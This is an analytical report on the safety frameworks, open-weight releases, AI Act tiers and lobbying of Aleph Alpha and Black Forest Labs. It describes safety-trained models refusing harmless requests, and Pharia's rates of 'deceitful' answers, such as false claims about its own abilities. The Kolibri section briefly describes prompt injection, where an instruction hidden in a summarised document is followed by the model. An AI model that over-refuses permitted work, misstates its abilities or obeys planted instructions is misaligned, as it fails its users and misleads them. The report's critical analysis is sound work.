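# Safety practices and public positions of German AI model developers

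## The companies, and what counts as a safety framework

A handful of German companies and research groups train their own foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted by others to many uses. None competes with the most capable general-purpose systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The two best known are Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which makes language models for public authorities and industry, and Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, which makes the FLUX image and video models. Both are frontier-adjacent developers. Because they train their own foundation models, they decide what goes into the training data, what to test before release and who gets access, but most of the public argument over AI safety concerns larger laboratories elsewhere.

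### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha on 27 February 2019, according to Europe Alternatives' company directory entry *Aleph Alpha*. The company has about 200 staff at four German sites, according to cash.ch's agency report *Aleph Alpha*. Aleph Alpha announced about 50 job cuts as a result of a strategy review that began in the second half of 2025. SAP, Bosch and Deutsche Bank were among the earlier investors, and Bosch left in early 2026, the stock-market site Aktiencheck reported in *Cohere und Aleph Alpha* (2026). Aleph Alpha was once seen as Germany's AI champion, but its 2023 revenue was below €1 million, according to the journalist Leo Marchandon, citing the latest public accounts.

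Aleph Alpha's main product since 2024 has been PhariaAI, software that companies and public authorities use to build and run AI applications on infrastructure they control. Aleph Alpha launched it with two small language models, Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control and a safety-trained variant, Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control-aligned. Each has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Europe Alternatives dates the company's turn away from training foundation models to September 2024. However, Gerke reported in *Ein Sprachmodell für lange Texte* that Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a German and English language model it had trained from scratch, in October 2026. The Canadian company Cohere is now taking over Aleph Alpha.

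The Pharia models were well behind the frontier when they appeared. Aleph Alpha's model card, *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control*, compares them with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects, the aligned Pharia model scored 52.5% and Llama 65.9%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the scores were 16.3% and 57.3%. Aleph Alpha had expected weak results on such tests, which it argues are poor indicators of performance in a particular use. Its own graders rated the control model and Llama almost equally on general instructions in German, at 3.10 and 3.08 on a five-point scale.

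In Aleph Alpha's own evaluation, Kolibri outperformed every compared model of similar size in both languages, according to *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* by the IBM engineer Kumar (2026). The French trade magazine LeMagIT, in *Kolibri* (2026), judged that it was not the best-performing open-weight reasoning model and instead named its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency as its strengths.

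### Black Forest Labs

The founders of Black Forest Labs include Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser, who had earlier written *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2022) with Dominik Lorenz and Björn Ommer. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Doing this on every pixel takes a lot of computation. In latent diffusion, a separate network first compresses the picture, the diffusion model removes noise from the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released on this basis in 2022, compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. This reduction helped make it possible to generate images on home computers.

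Black Forest Labs launched publicly in August 2024 with the FLUX.1 models and $31 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). It has since raised more than $450 million, most of it in a December 2025 round that valued the company at $3.25 billion, and has a team of 100 in Freiburg and San Francisco. The company says platforms including Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft build on its models.

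The company is close to the front in image and video generation. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) introduced a generation of models in July that was trained on images, video and audio together. In the company's preliminary comparisons, people preferred its videos to those of Runway Gen-4.5 in 77% of cases, but to those of Seedance 2.0 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash in only 52%. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), the newest model, which dates from 3 December 2026, ranks above Google's Nano Banana 2.1 in third-party ratings, with quality "better than almost every other model". These are the company's claims about its own products, and they cover only images and video. No FLUX model competes with the leading language models at writing software or doing research.

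### Open weights

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file, run the model on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface (API). Open-weight developers let others download the file. Black Forest Labs does both. Its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes the company's October download, which contains a base model for fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour), a faster distilled version, and versions that store each number less precisely to save memory.

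The memory saving determines who can run the model. At one byte each, Klein's 5.6 billion parameters take up 5.6 gigabytes. That leaves some room on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes, although the component that processes the prompt also needs memory. Clubic's *Pas besoin d’un PC de luxe... Cette IA génère des images bluffantes* reports that NVIDIA measured just under nine seconds to generate a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image on a GeForce RTX 4070. Users can also train a LoRA, a small add-on file that steers the model towards a style, a character or a kind of image. Kolibri's weights take up about 78 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary home computer.

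A model can have open weights without being open in other respects. Kumar notes that Aleph Alpha released Kolibri's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but kept the rights to its training code. The company published Pharia's training code as well as its weights, but allowed only non-commercial research and educational use.

The operator of a hosted model can check requests before the model processes them and outputs before the user sees them. It can also keep records, close accounts, or quickly replace the model. It may choose not to use these powers. Aleph Alpha states that it neither inspects nor logs requests to its API, though it does pursue violations it learns of and can terminate accounts. With a downloaded model, the person running it holds all of these controls. Aleph Alpha warns its customers that a foundation model contains no content filter and that they must add one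 in the application around it. The only protections that come with the download are those in the weights, such as the effects of leaving material out of the training data or of training the model to refuse, and fine-tuning can weaken these.

An open-weight developer also cannot take back a release. It can delete the download page, tighten the licence for the next version, or sue a user it can identify, but copies already downloaded will keep working. If testers discover a month after release that a model readily produces something harmful, a provider that hosts the model can block such requests the same day, while an open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but users who prefer the old one will keep it.

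Customers may want this permanence. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI, which a state or company can run under its own legal and technical control. Kumar says the appeal is that a ministry or a car supplier can run Kolibri on its own servers, where nobody else can change the model or switch it off. Nobody else can change or switch off a copy run by a user with bad intentions either.

### What a safety framework contains

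A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties named dangerous capabilities to tests, thresholds and required safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. A complete framework also includes a rule for halting.

A hypothetical developer fears that its language model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. The capability named in its policy is practical guidance through laboratory work that the person could not otherwise finish. The threshold sets how much help is too much, for example when novices with the model complete twice as many steps as novices with only a search engine. To test this, the developer gives two groups of volunteers a harmless stand-in virus and the same deadline. It uses a version of the model without trained refusals, since a determined user might remove them. If the novices with the model complete three times as many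 steps, the policy requires the developer to offer the model only through its own servers, with a filter for virology protocols as a safeguard. Under the halting rule, if outside testers get past the filter, the developer may not release the model until it has fixed the problem.

The threshold and the halting rule are the most important parts of a safety framework. A developer that doesn't fix a threshold in advance can judge any result acceptable, and without a halting rule it can release a model even after acknowledging that a safeguard is missing.

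The server-side filter in the example would not protect an open-weight model, because it does not come with the download. An open-weight developer would have to build the protection into the model, for instance by removing virology from the training data, and then test whether it survives fine-tuning. If it does not, the only safeguard left is to withhold the weights. A developer of image models could write a similar framework. The named capability might be turning a photograph of a real person into a sexual image, and the threshold might be a success rate across a fixed set of attempts.

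Developers also publish acceptable-use policies, model cards and ethics statements, which readers can mistake for safety frameworks. An acceptable-use policy sets rules for users but doesn't specify what the developer must do before release. Aleph Alpha, for example, prohibits uses of its Pharia models including terrorism, human trafficking, malicious code and military applications, and threatens violators with legal action. A model card describes a finished model. The Pharia card covers architecture, training data, test scores and known weaknesses, and includes the share of unsafe answers, but it sets no threshold at which Aleph Alpha would have withheld a model. An ethics statement expresses values without a way to measure whether the developer has followed them. In the same card, Aleph Alpha asks people to use the models "following ethical standards", but no test result could show that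 the company had broken this statement.

A legal duty also differs from a company's own framework, which the company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. The law binds developers whether or not they have promised anything, and they cannot change it themselves.

### The two tiers of the EU AI Act

The most relevant statute is the EU AI Act, which uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for what engineers call a foundation model. It sets two tiers of duties. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source releases are exempt from some of the documentation duties. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious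 incidents and secure the models against attack. A voluntary code helps companies meet these duties. On its web page about the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the upper tier as applying to a small number of providers of the most advanced models. Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs have both signed the code.

Training compute largely determines a model's tier. It is measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models, which must also be able to generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The same threshold therefore applies to language models and to image and video generators such as FLUX. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute was used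 to train it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Aleph Alpha reports that pre-training the Pharia models took 2.75 × 10²³ operations on one type of chip and 1.68 × 10²³ on another, or 4.43 × 10²³ in total. The chip hours and speeds in the same model card give about 4.6 × 10²³, so the reported total is plausible. It is more than four times the lower threshold of 10²³ and about 1/23 of the upper threshold of 10²⁵. Pre-training took 452,000 chip hours, equivalent to about ten and a half weeks on 256 chips running continuously. At that pace, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about four and a half years.

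As a rule of thumb, training other German language models takes about six operations per parameter for every training token (a word or piece of a word). Kolibri and Soofi S are both mixtures of experts, models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the estimate counts only that active fraction. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents Soofi S, an open German and English model that its developers trained on Deutsche Telekom's computing cluster in Munich.

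| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Distance below 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharia-1-LLM-7B | 7.04 billion | 7.7 trillion | 4.4 × 10²³ (reported) | 23 times |
| Kolibri | 3.46 billion | about 24 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ (estimate) | 20 times |
| Soofi S | 3 billion | about 27 trillion | 4.9 × 10²³ (estimate) | 21 times |

The estimates are probably too low, because the Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, and Aleph Alpha used other companies' models to rephrase web text for Kolibri. Even if that doubled Kolibri's total, it would still be only a tenth of the upper compute threshold. Unless the Commission designates one of these three models, its developer has at most the documentation and copyright duties, and any threshold it set for dangerous capabilities would be voluntary.

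The position of FLUX is less certain. Black Forest Labs writes that it "significantly scaled up compute and data resources" for FLUX 3, but gives no figure. By the same rule of thumb, a model of Klein's size would pass 10²³ operations after about 3 trillion training tokens and would need 300 trillion to reach 10²⁵, though the rule comes from language models and fits image models only loosely. This makes the upper tier unlikely for Klein but leaves the question open for the full FLUX 3 model, which was also trained on video and audio.

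## Aleph Alpha's language models: documentation, explainability and safety testing

Aleph Alpha has released three main generations of language models: Luminous, Pharia and Kolibri. The EU AI Act has so far not required safety tests for any of them, so the company has largely decided for itself which tests to run and which results to publish.

### Luminous

Luminous came in three sizes, Base, Extended and Supreme. The model directory LLM Reference dates them to October 2022. Aleph Alpha's *Performance Report Luminous* puts the training data at about 400 billion tokens for the smallest model and 588 billion for the largest, in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. The models were proprietary. Customers used them through an API, and the public could try them on a web page called the Playground.

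In its basic form, Luminous was a completion model, which continues a user's text with words that are likely to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT start out the same way, but their developers then train them further to answer questions and refuse some requests. Without that training, a model given the start of a hateful sentence will often complete it.

Luminous's outputs drew public criticism in late 2023. The Playground version portrayed Muslims and women negatively and produced arguments in favour of Hitler and National Socialism, according to *Aleph Alpha Europe's KI Luminous in criticism*, a summary by the Austrian fact-checking organisation Mimikama. Mimikama says the newspapers Zeit and Tagesspiegel and the technology site Golem confirmed the results. A retelling of Golem's test, *Heidelberg AI sees gays as “perpetrators”* (2023), gives one of the prompts as "Reasons: Hitler had positive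 effects because...". The model continued, roughly, that he had brought the Germans together and was a symbol of national unity.

Aleph Alpha responded that it provides services to companies and organisations, not to end users. Mimikama mentions one such service, an assistant that helps Baden-Württemberg's administration create templates and search documents. The company also adjusted its filters and replaced the term "European values" on its website with "sovereign AI".

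The Hitler prompt was worded to elicit praise, so the answer shows that Luminous would go along with a leading question, but not how often it would write such things unprompted. Aleph Alpha's reply is also partly convincing, because a civil servant looking for a template is unlikely to type that sentence. But these points are weaker grounds for dismissing the negative portrayals of Muslims and women. An office that uses a model to summarise applications or draft letters deals with people from both groups, and bias in that work could do more damage than an offensive answer on a test page.

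### AtMan: explaining an answer by reducing attention

Aleph Alpha's main technical contribution to trustworthiness is a method that shows which parts of the input an answer depended on. It does not restrict what a model writes. Deiseroth, Deb, Weinbach and colleagues (2023) described the method in *AtMan*, short for "attention manipulation". Weinbach co-founded Aleph Alpha, and German federal and Hessian state research programmes supported the work.

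A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as a series of tokens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates for every token how much weight to give to the tokens before it, and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. If the model gives a token little weight, that token has little effect on what the model writes next.

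AtMan makes use of this. It runs the model on the unchanged input and records the probability of the answer. Then it picks one input token, scales down the attention to that token throughout the network, runs the model again and records the new probability. It repeats the procedure for every token. The influence of token *i* on an answer *y* is the resulting fall in log probability:

influence(*i*) = log p(*y* | full input) − log p(*y* | attention to *i* reduced)

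A large positive value means that the model's answer depended heavily on the token. A value near zero means that the token made hardly any difference, and a negative value means that it made a different answer more likely.

Suppose a city office gives a model the text "The permit fee is 60 euros. The late fee is 25 euros." and asks what a permit costs. The model answers "60" with a probability of 0.80. All the numbers in this example are invented.

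| Token with reduced attention | Probability of "60" | Influence (natural logarithm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "permit" | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| "60" | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| "late" | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| "25" | 0.84 | −0.05 |

Software could colour the words by these values. A clerk would see "60" highlighted strongly and "permit" more faintly, which suggests that the answer came from the right sentence. If "late" and "25" had the highest values for an answer of "25", the clerk could see that the model had drawn on the wrong line.

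Reducing one token at a time works badly when the same information occurs twice. If the permit fee also appeared in a heading, the model could still use one mention when AtMan reduced the other. The probability might fall only from 0.80 to 0.78 in either case, so both mentions would look unimportant. AtMan can therefore reduce groups of similar tokens together. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the tokens' internal representations, which are lists of numbers that can be treated as directions in space. Grouping is especially useful for images, in which many neighbouring patches may show parts of one object.

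Many competing methods use gradients. They run the model forwards to get an answer and then backwards to calculate how sensitive that answer is to each part of the input. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them almost doubles memory use. AtMan needs only forward passes. If it treats each token separately, a text of a thousand tokens requires about a thousand passes, but they are independent and can run in parallel. A company can do this on the servers that already run its model.

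Deiseroth and colleagues compared AtMan with gradient-based methods on text and images. For text they used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in which people have marked the answers. A good explanation should give the marked words more influence than the rest of the passage. For images they used pictures in which people had marked the objects, and checked whether the highlighted area matched the object that the model named. AtMan outperformed the gradient-based methods on several measures and needed almost no additional memory.

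These tests show that AtMan tends to highlight where a person would look for the answer. They are weaker evidence that it correctly describes how the model arrived at the answer, because a model might rely on a clue that no human reader would use. An accurate explanation would then highlight that clue and get a poor score for it.

AtMan's value for safety is also limited. It measures influence, not truth, so if the city's text contained an outdated fee, AtMan would highlight the wrong number just as strongly. It covers only the input, so in the Hitler example it could show which words of the prompt most affected the continuation, but not which training texts led the model to continue that way. It also explains an answer only after the model has given it, so it doesn't block harmful output or find dangerous prompts that nobody has tried.

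A more realistic use is to check whether an answer is based on the supplied document at all. If no passage had much influence on the answer, the model probably drew on its training or made something up, and the clerk knows to look for another source. Aleph Alpha promised more when it presented the explanation function in Luminous. Jonas Andrulis, then chief executive, said that such transparency would enable the use of generative AI for "critical tasks in law, healthcare, and banking". To support that claim, a study would have to show that lawyers or doctors catch more errors with these explanations than without them. The comparisons on marked passages and pictures did not test this.

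### Pharia: one model with safety training and one without

Aleph Alpha released Pharia-1-LLM-7B in August 2024. The company's Open Aleph License limited the public download to non-commercial use, but paying customers could use the weights and code commercially. Techzine's *Aleph Alpha's open source LLMs fully comply with the AI Act* presented the models as proof that compliance was feasible. In the model card, Aleph Alpha wrote more cautiously that it had accounted "to the extent possible and foreseeable" for the Act's obligations, which began to apply a year later.

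The "control" and "control-aligned" versions share the same pre-training and instruction training. Aleph Alpha then trained the aligned version further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, while a comparison with the original model limits how much the model changes. Aleph Alpha created datasets for this step to correct errors it had seen in the control version.

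The company recommends the aligned version for chat. It describes the control version as a starting point that customers can align to their own preferences, and as suitable for critical applications "without the risk of shutdown behavior". It does not define that phrase, which most likely refers to refusals. Safety training can make a model decline harmless requests because they contain alarming words. For example, a model might refuse to summarize witness statements about an assault for a police department because they describe violence.

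Aleph Alpha measured the safety trade-off by giving both versions and two competing models prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers. Human experts and another company's language model graded the answers without being told which model had written them.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Deceitful answers | Quality (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.1% | 0.4% | 4.30 |
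| Pharia control-aligned | 8.9% | 1.3% | 4.14 |
| Pharia control | 35.0% | 5.1% | 3.27 |

The additional training cut the share of unsafe answers by about three quarters, but the aligned version still gave them about three times as often as Llama. It also did worse than both competitors on "deceitful" answers, a category that covers made-up information and false claims about the model's own abilities, such as a claim that it can book a hotel.

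Aleph Alpha publishes neither the prompts nor their number. If each prompt counts once, the smallest set that could produce all these percentages has 237 prompts. That would mean 21 unsafe answers from the aligned Pharia model, 12 from Mistral and 7 from Llama. At that size, the difference between Pharia and Mistral could be due to chance, while the difference between Pharia and Llama probably isn't. The definition of "unsafe" is also very broad, covering anything harmful, anything likely to cause offence and anything that enables the user to do harm. Pharia's 8.9% therefore doesn't distinguish rude jokes from working instructions for a weapon.

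DPO also affected performance outside safety. The share of answers that followed all instructions rose from 52.7% to 56.8% on general tasks, and the score on grade-school arithmetic rose from 1.4% to 16.3%. But the aligned version's answers missed the requested length by 139% on average, compared with 70% for the control version. A customer who needs short texts of a fixed length could therefore prefer the control version for reasons unrelated to refusals.

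The card also includes examples of the model's failures. Asked how best to insult a neighbour, the model suggested name-calling and mockery of the neighbour's appearance. Asked for the name of "our new Software engineer", it answered "John Doe", which Aleph Alpha lists under systemic biases. It gave the square root of 2,929,283,734 as about 481, when the correct value is about 54,123. Publishing such failures is useful, but a customer can't learn from single examples how often the model assumes that an engineer is a man, and the card includes no bias test that measures this.

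More surprisingly, Aleph Alpha gives no refusal rate for either version, on harmful or harmless requests, even though it cites the risk of "shutdown behavior" as a reason to choose the control version. It also reports no attempt to remove the aligned version's safety training by fine-tuning, although anyone with the weights could try. The card contains no tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. That is less serious for a model of this size, which failed most grade-school arithmetic problems and was unlikely to guide anyone through laboratory work. The card mentions red-teaming only as a measure customers could take in their own applications.

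When choosing training data, Aleph Alpha excluded 4.58 million popular websites, including pornographic sites, social networks, forums and online shops, to reduce harmful material and personal data. It also filtered documents by language, length and repetition, and says it did no further curation. These filters remove much of the abusive language found online, but they do not target dangerous technical knowledge, and the company added textbooks and scientific texts.

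Aleph Alpha leaves much of the remaining safety work to its customers. It describes the control version as "not safety-aligned at all" and expects it to undergo further fine-tuning before it reaches end users. It advises customers to check the model's output, use explainability checks as an audit trail and tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and it offers to help. This division of labour is reasonable for a ministry with technical staff and a support contract, but a person who downloads the control version from the internet has neither, and that version answered unsafely 35% of the time.

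Aleph Alpha used the same non-commercial licence for a later family of experimental models. The company's *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft* describes these models, in which a network that reads individual characters replaces the component of Meta's Llama 3.1 that splits text into tokens.

### Kolibri: fewer restrictions and more abilities

Unlike the earlier terms for Pharia, Kolibri's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use the model commercially and contains no list of prohibited uses. LLM Reference also lists a Kolibri 1.1, dated 23 November 2026, under the same licence.

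Aleph Alpha noted in the Pharia card that language models "are not agents", but Kolibri can call external tools, and Gerke reports that the company suggests using it to query other software and execute code. Harmful text from Pharia had no effect until a person acted on it, whereas Kolibri can carry out an action itself if a customer connects it to the right systems. A test like the one for Pharia, which graded only written answers, would miss some of the resulting risks. For instance, someone might hide an instruction in a document that Kolibri is supposed to summarise, and the model might follow it. Kolibri can take in 262,144 tokens, or several hundred pages, at once without extrapolating beyond its training, so the instruction could be anywhere in a very long text.

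Aleph Alpha documented Kolibri at far greater length than Pharia. Kolibri has a model card and, according to Kumar, a 189-page technical report. The card lists other companies' models that helped prepare the training data. Google's Gemma 4 rephrased English web texts and Mistral-NeMo rephrased German ones, while Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled examples for the filters that select good texts.

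This last step could introduce political bias. If a Chinese model gave low marks to texts that criticise the Chinese government, a filter using those marks would remove some of them, and Kolibri would learn less from them. Aleph Alpha had measured political bias in Chinese open models, and Kumar reports that the company filtered Kolibri's training data to counter it. This goes further than what the company did about politics in the Pharia card, where it printed an answer in favour of phasing out coal power and advised customers to check the output themselves.

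However, a filter for political bias does not make a model refuse requests for malicious code, and refusals received little attention in coverage of the launch. Gerke wrote mainly about the architecture, the memory requirements and long documents. cash.ch quoted Weinbach on the model's ability to reason in German and chief executive Ilhan Scheer on customers' control over how they use AI. Refusals and their resistance to fine-tuning matter more for Kolibri than they did for Pharia, because Kolibri's permissive licence lets companies that have no contract with Aleph Alpha build products on the model.

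### Outside assessments of transparency

Researchers led by Stanford University publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including data sources, the energy used in training and the results of risk evaluations. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers, none of them German. Aleph Alpha took part in the second edition in May 2024, and Luminous received 75 points, compared with an average of 58. AI21 Labs of Israel received the same score, and only StarCoder, an open model for writing software, scored higher, with 85.

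A high score in this index does not mean that a model is safe, because developers get credit for publishing test results whether the results are good or bad. Developers supplied much of the information for the 2024 edition themselves. A total score can also hide how little a developer discloses about safety. In the 2023 edition, the ten companies met on average 62% of the criteria on capabilities, but only 24% on risks and 26% on mitigations.

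The result for Luminous is now mainly of historical interest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covered thirteen companies, but not Aleph Alpha or any other German developer. It found that the average score had fallen to 40 points.

The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, took a much less favourable view of Luminous. The model's details were marked as "deprecated", and the reviewers found no demonstration or documentation. They wondered whether Luminous had ever been a working language model, or whether Aleph Alpha had relabelled another provider's service. That suspicion goes too far, because journalists had obtained answers from the Playground and the company had published a performance report with details of the training. But the missing documents make it hard to check the 75 points today or to find out what Aleph Alpha told customers about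 the model's risks at the time.

Pharia ranked in the middle of the European Open Source AI Index, whose reviewers consider it an open-weight model rather than a truly open-source one. They rated the documentation of its architecture and computing resources above average but found no scientific paper on it and no code specific to its training. Aleph Alpha had announced at the launch that it was publishing "the entire code base used to train the models". The company did release Scaling, its general software for training large models, which partly reconciles its announcement with the reviewers' findings. But according to the index, the settings and scripts for Pharia itself are missing, and without them an outside researcher could not repeat the training.

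Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance*, a post about signing the EU's code of practice, cites "transparent model cards" as proof that the company has led by example. The Pharia model card supports this claim for computing power, data filters and known errors, but less well for safety tests, for which it gives percentages without the prompts used.

A more recent comparison is *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, Aleph Alpha's core market. It rated the transparency of 39 models from 13 providers using 21 questions based on the documentation requirements of the EU AI Act. The Swiss model Apertus 70B came first with 38 of 42 points, and the average was 26.9. No German model was in the top ten, which also included a smaller Apertus model and models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The study appeared in June 2026, four months before Kolibri, so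 it did not rate that model, which Aleph Alpha says it built with the Act in mind "from the ground up".

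## Aleph Alpha's position on binding rules for foundation models in 2023

In 2023 the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and its institutions disagreed over whether the law should set any binding rules for foundation models. Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate how people use a model, not the model itself. The German government took a similar position that autumn, and campaigners have blamed Aleph Alpha for weakening the Act.

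### From the Parliament's draft to the compromise

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal classified AI by its use. The proposal prohibited some uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones and required transparency for certain low-risk ones, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk. Foundation models did not fit this system well, because the same model can summarise football reports in one product and rank job applicants in another.

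On 11 May 2023, two committees of the European Parliament voted to regulate foundation models themselves. According to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*, providers would have faced new obligations on design, development and data. Article 28b of the draft required them to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law before and during development. They would also have had to document any remaining risks, write extensive technical documentation and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The Parliament adopted its position in June.

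Jonas Andrulis, then Aleph Alpha's chief executive, spoke about the draft on 24 May at a hearing of the digital affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The conservative CDU/CSU group had proposed him as an expert, according to the Bundestag's witness list (2023). The verbatim record, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), shows that he wanted as little regulation as possible. He objected to impact assessments and vague legal terms, and wanted copyright and data protection left to their own laws. He also said that companies wanted to take responsibility for the technology and that transparency mattered.

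The negotiations between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission ran into trouble on 9 November. In a working group of the member states, some governments opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. By then the Parliament and Spain, which chaired the member states' negotiations, had proposed a compromise under which only "high-impact" models would face stricter duties, including red-teaming before release and outside audits afterwards.

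Germany, France and Italy reached their own agreement on 18 November, according to Baker McKenzie (2023). Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains this as voluntary rules that would bind a company once it signed up, with no sanctions at first. According to Agence Europe, developers would publish data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines.

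These data sheets would have been useful, but they would not have required developers to fix anything, so a developer could have reported a serious bias and released the model anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* objected that codes of conduct lack legal force and that companies could choose the rules they prefer. Aleph Alpha's Pharia model card contains no bias test, so it might not have met even the requirement for bias studies.

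The negotiators reached a political compromise on 8 December that gave the Act two tiers of duties and required risk assessment only in the upper tier. The Act therefore included binding rules for models, which the three governments had opposed, but not the broad risk duties that the Parliament had wanted for all models.

Four days later, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the result. It said that recent changes would probably prevent overregulation in some areas, but that undefined legal terms still put smaller providers at risk. It also promised to implement the requirements "in an exemplary manner". Andrulis's later comments were also mixed. In January 2024 he said the Act risked diverting founders' energy from innovation to compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024). MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph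 Alpha CEO says* quotes him as calling earlier drafts "much worse".

### Access to the government and evidence of influence

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Those it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing. In August Andrulis also met the whole cabinet at its retreat in Meseberg. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, obtained lobbying papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models.

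Aleph Alpha's first entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), also lists the AI Act as a target of its lobbying. The entry, dated 17 August, gives the number of employees involved in lobbying as 51 to 60, probably by mistake, since it names only five people. The updated entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists the equivalent of 0.35 full-time lobbying staff and spending of €30,001 to €40,000 for all of 2023. On those figures, Aleph Alpha spent very little to gain its access to politicians, presumably because they wanted to meet the head of Germany's best-known AI company.

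It is less clear whether these contacts changed the government's position. Corporate Europe Observatory claims that lobbying by Aleph Alpha and its French competitor Mistral "tipped the scales". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law, also attributes the joint paper to pressure from the two companies. Both rely largely on the contacts, the timing and the similarity between the companies' demands and the governments' proposal. The positions were indeed similar. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that the joint paper placed the inherent risks in the application of AI and not in the technology. Aleph Alpha had made the same argument.

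However, others in Germany had also made this argument. At the May hearing, before any of the 12 meetings, Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of the federal cybersecurity agency, said that regulation should focus on applications, with only a few rules at the level below. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, wanted rules for models to be the exception. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the main German and French industry associations wrote to the negotiators on 17 November to oppose the two-tier approach. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes how the largest US companies also lobbied to limit the regulation of foundation models, with support from large member states.

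The evidence of influence is stronger for France. After a dinner with President Macron, Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no comparable first-hand account for Berlin. It quotes Andrulis as saying of the final text that "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line," but he doesn't say whose work it was. Aleph Alpha probably strengthened a position the German government already had other reasons to take, but this evidence doesn't show that the government would have decided differently without the company.

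### The argument for regulating uses

Aleph Alpha based its argument on the claim that risk arises when someone applies a model. Andrulis told the committee that the draft sometimes read like a law requiring computer manufacturers to prevent their customers from writing nasty letters. Rasmus Rothe, chairman of the German AI Association, to which Aleph Alpha belongs, said that the same model could write a birthday card or spread fake news. Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral, compared language models to the programming language C in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023). He argued that although people can write malware in C, the law bans the malware rather than C itself.

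Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, answered by comparing a foundation model to clay that a company shapes into a vase or an ashtray and sells to a customer. If the clay is toxic, the vase will be too. Similarly, she argued, a model's bias and poor explainability pass into everything that others make from it. She therefore wanted the model's developer, the company that builds the product and the user each to bear some liability.

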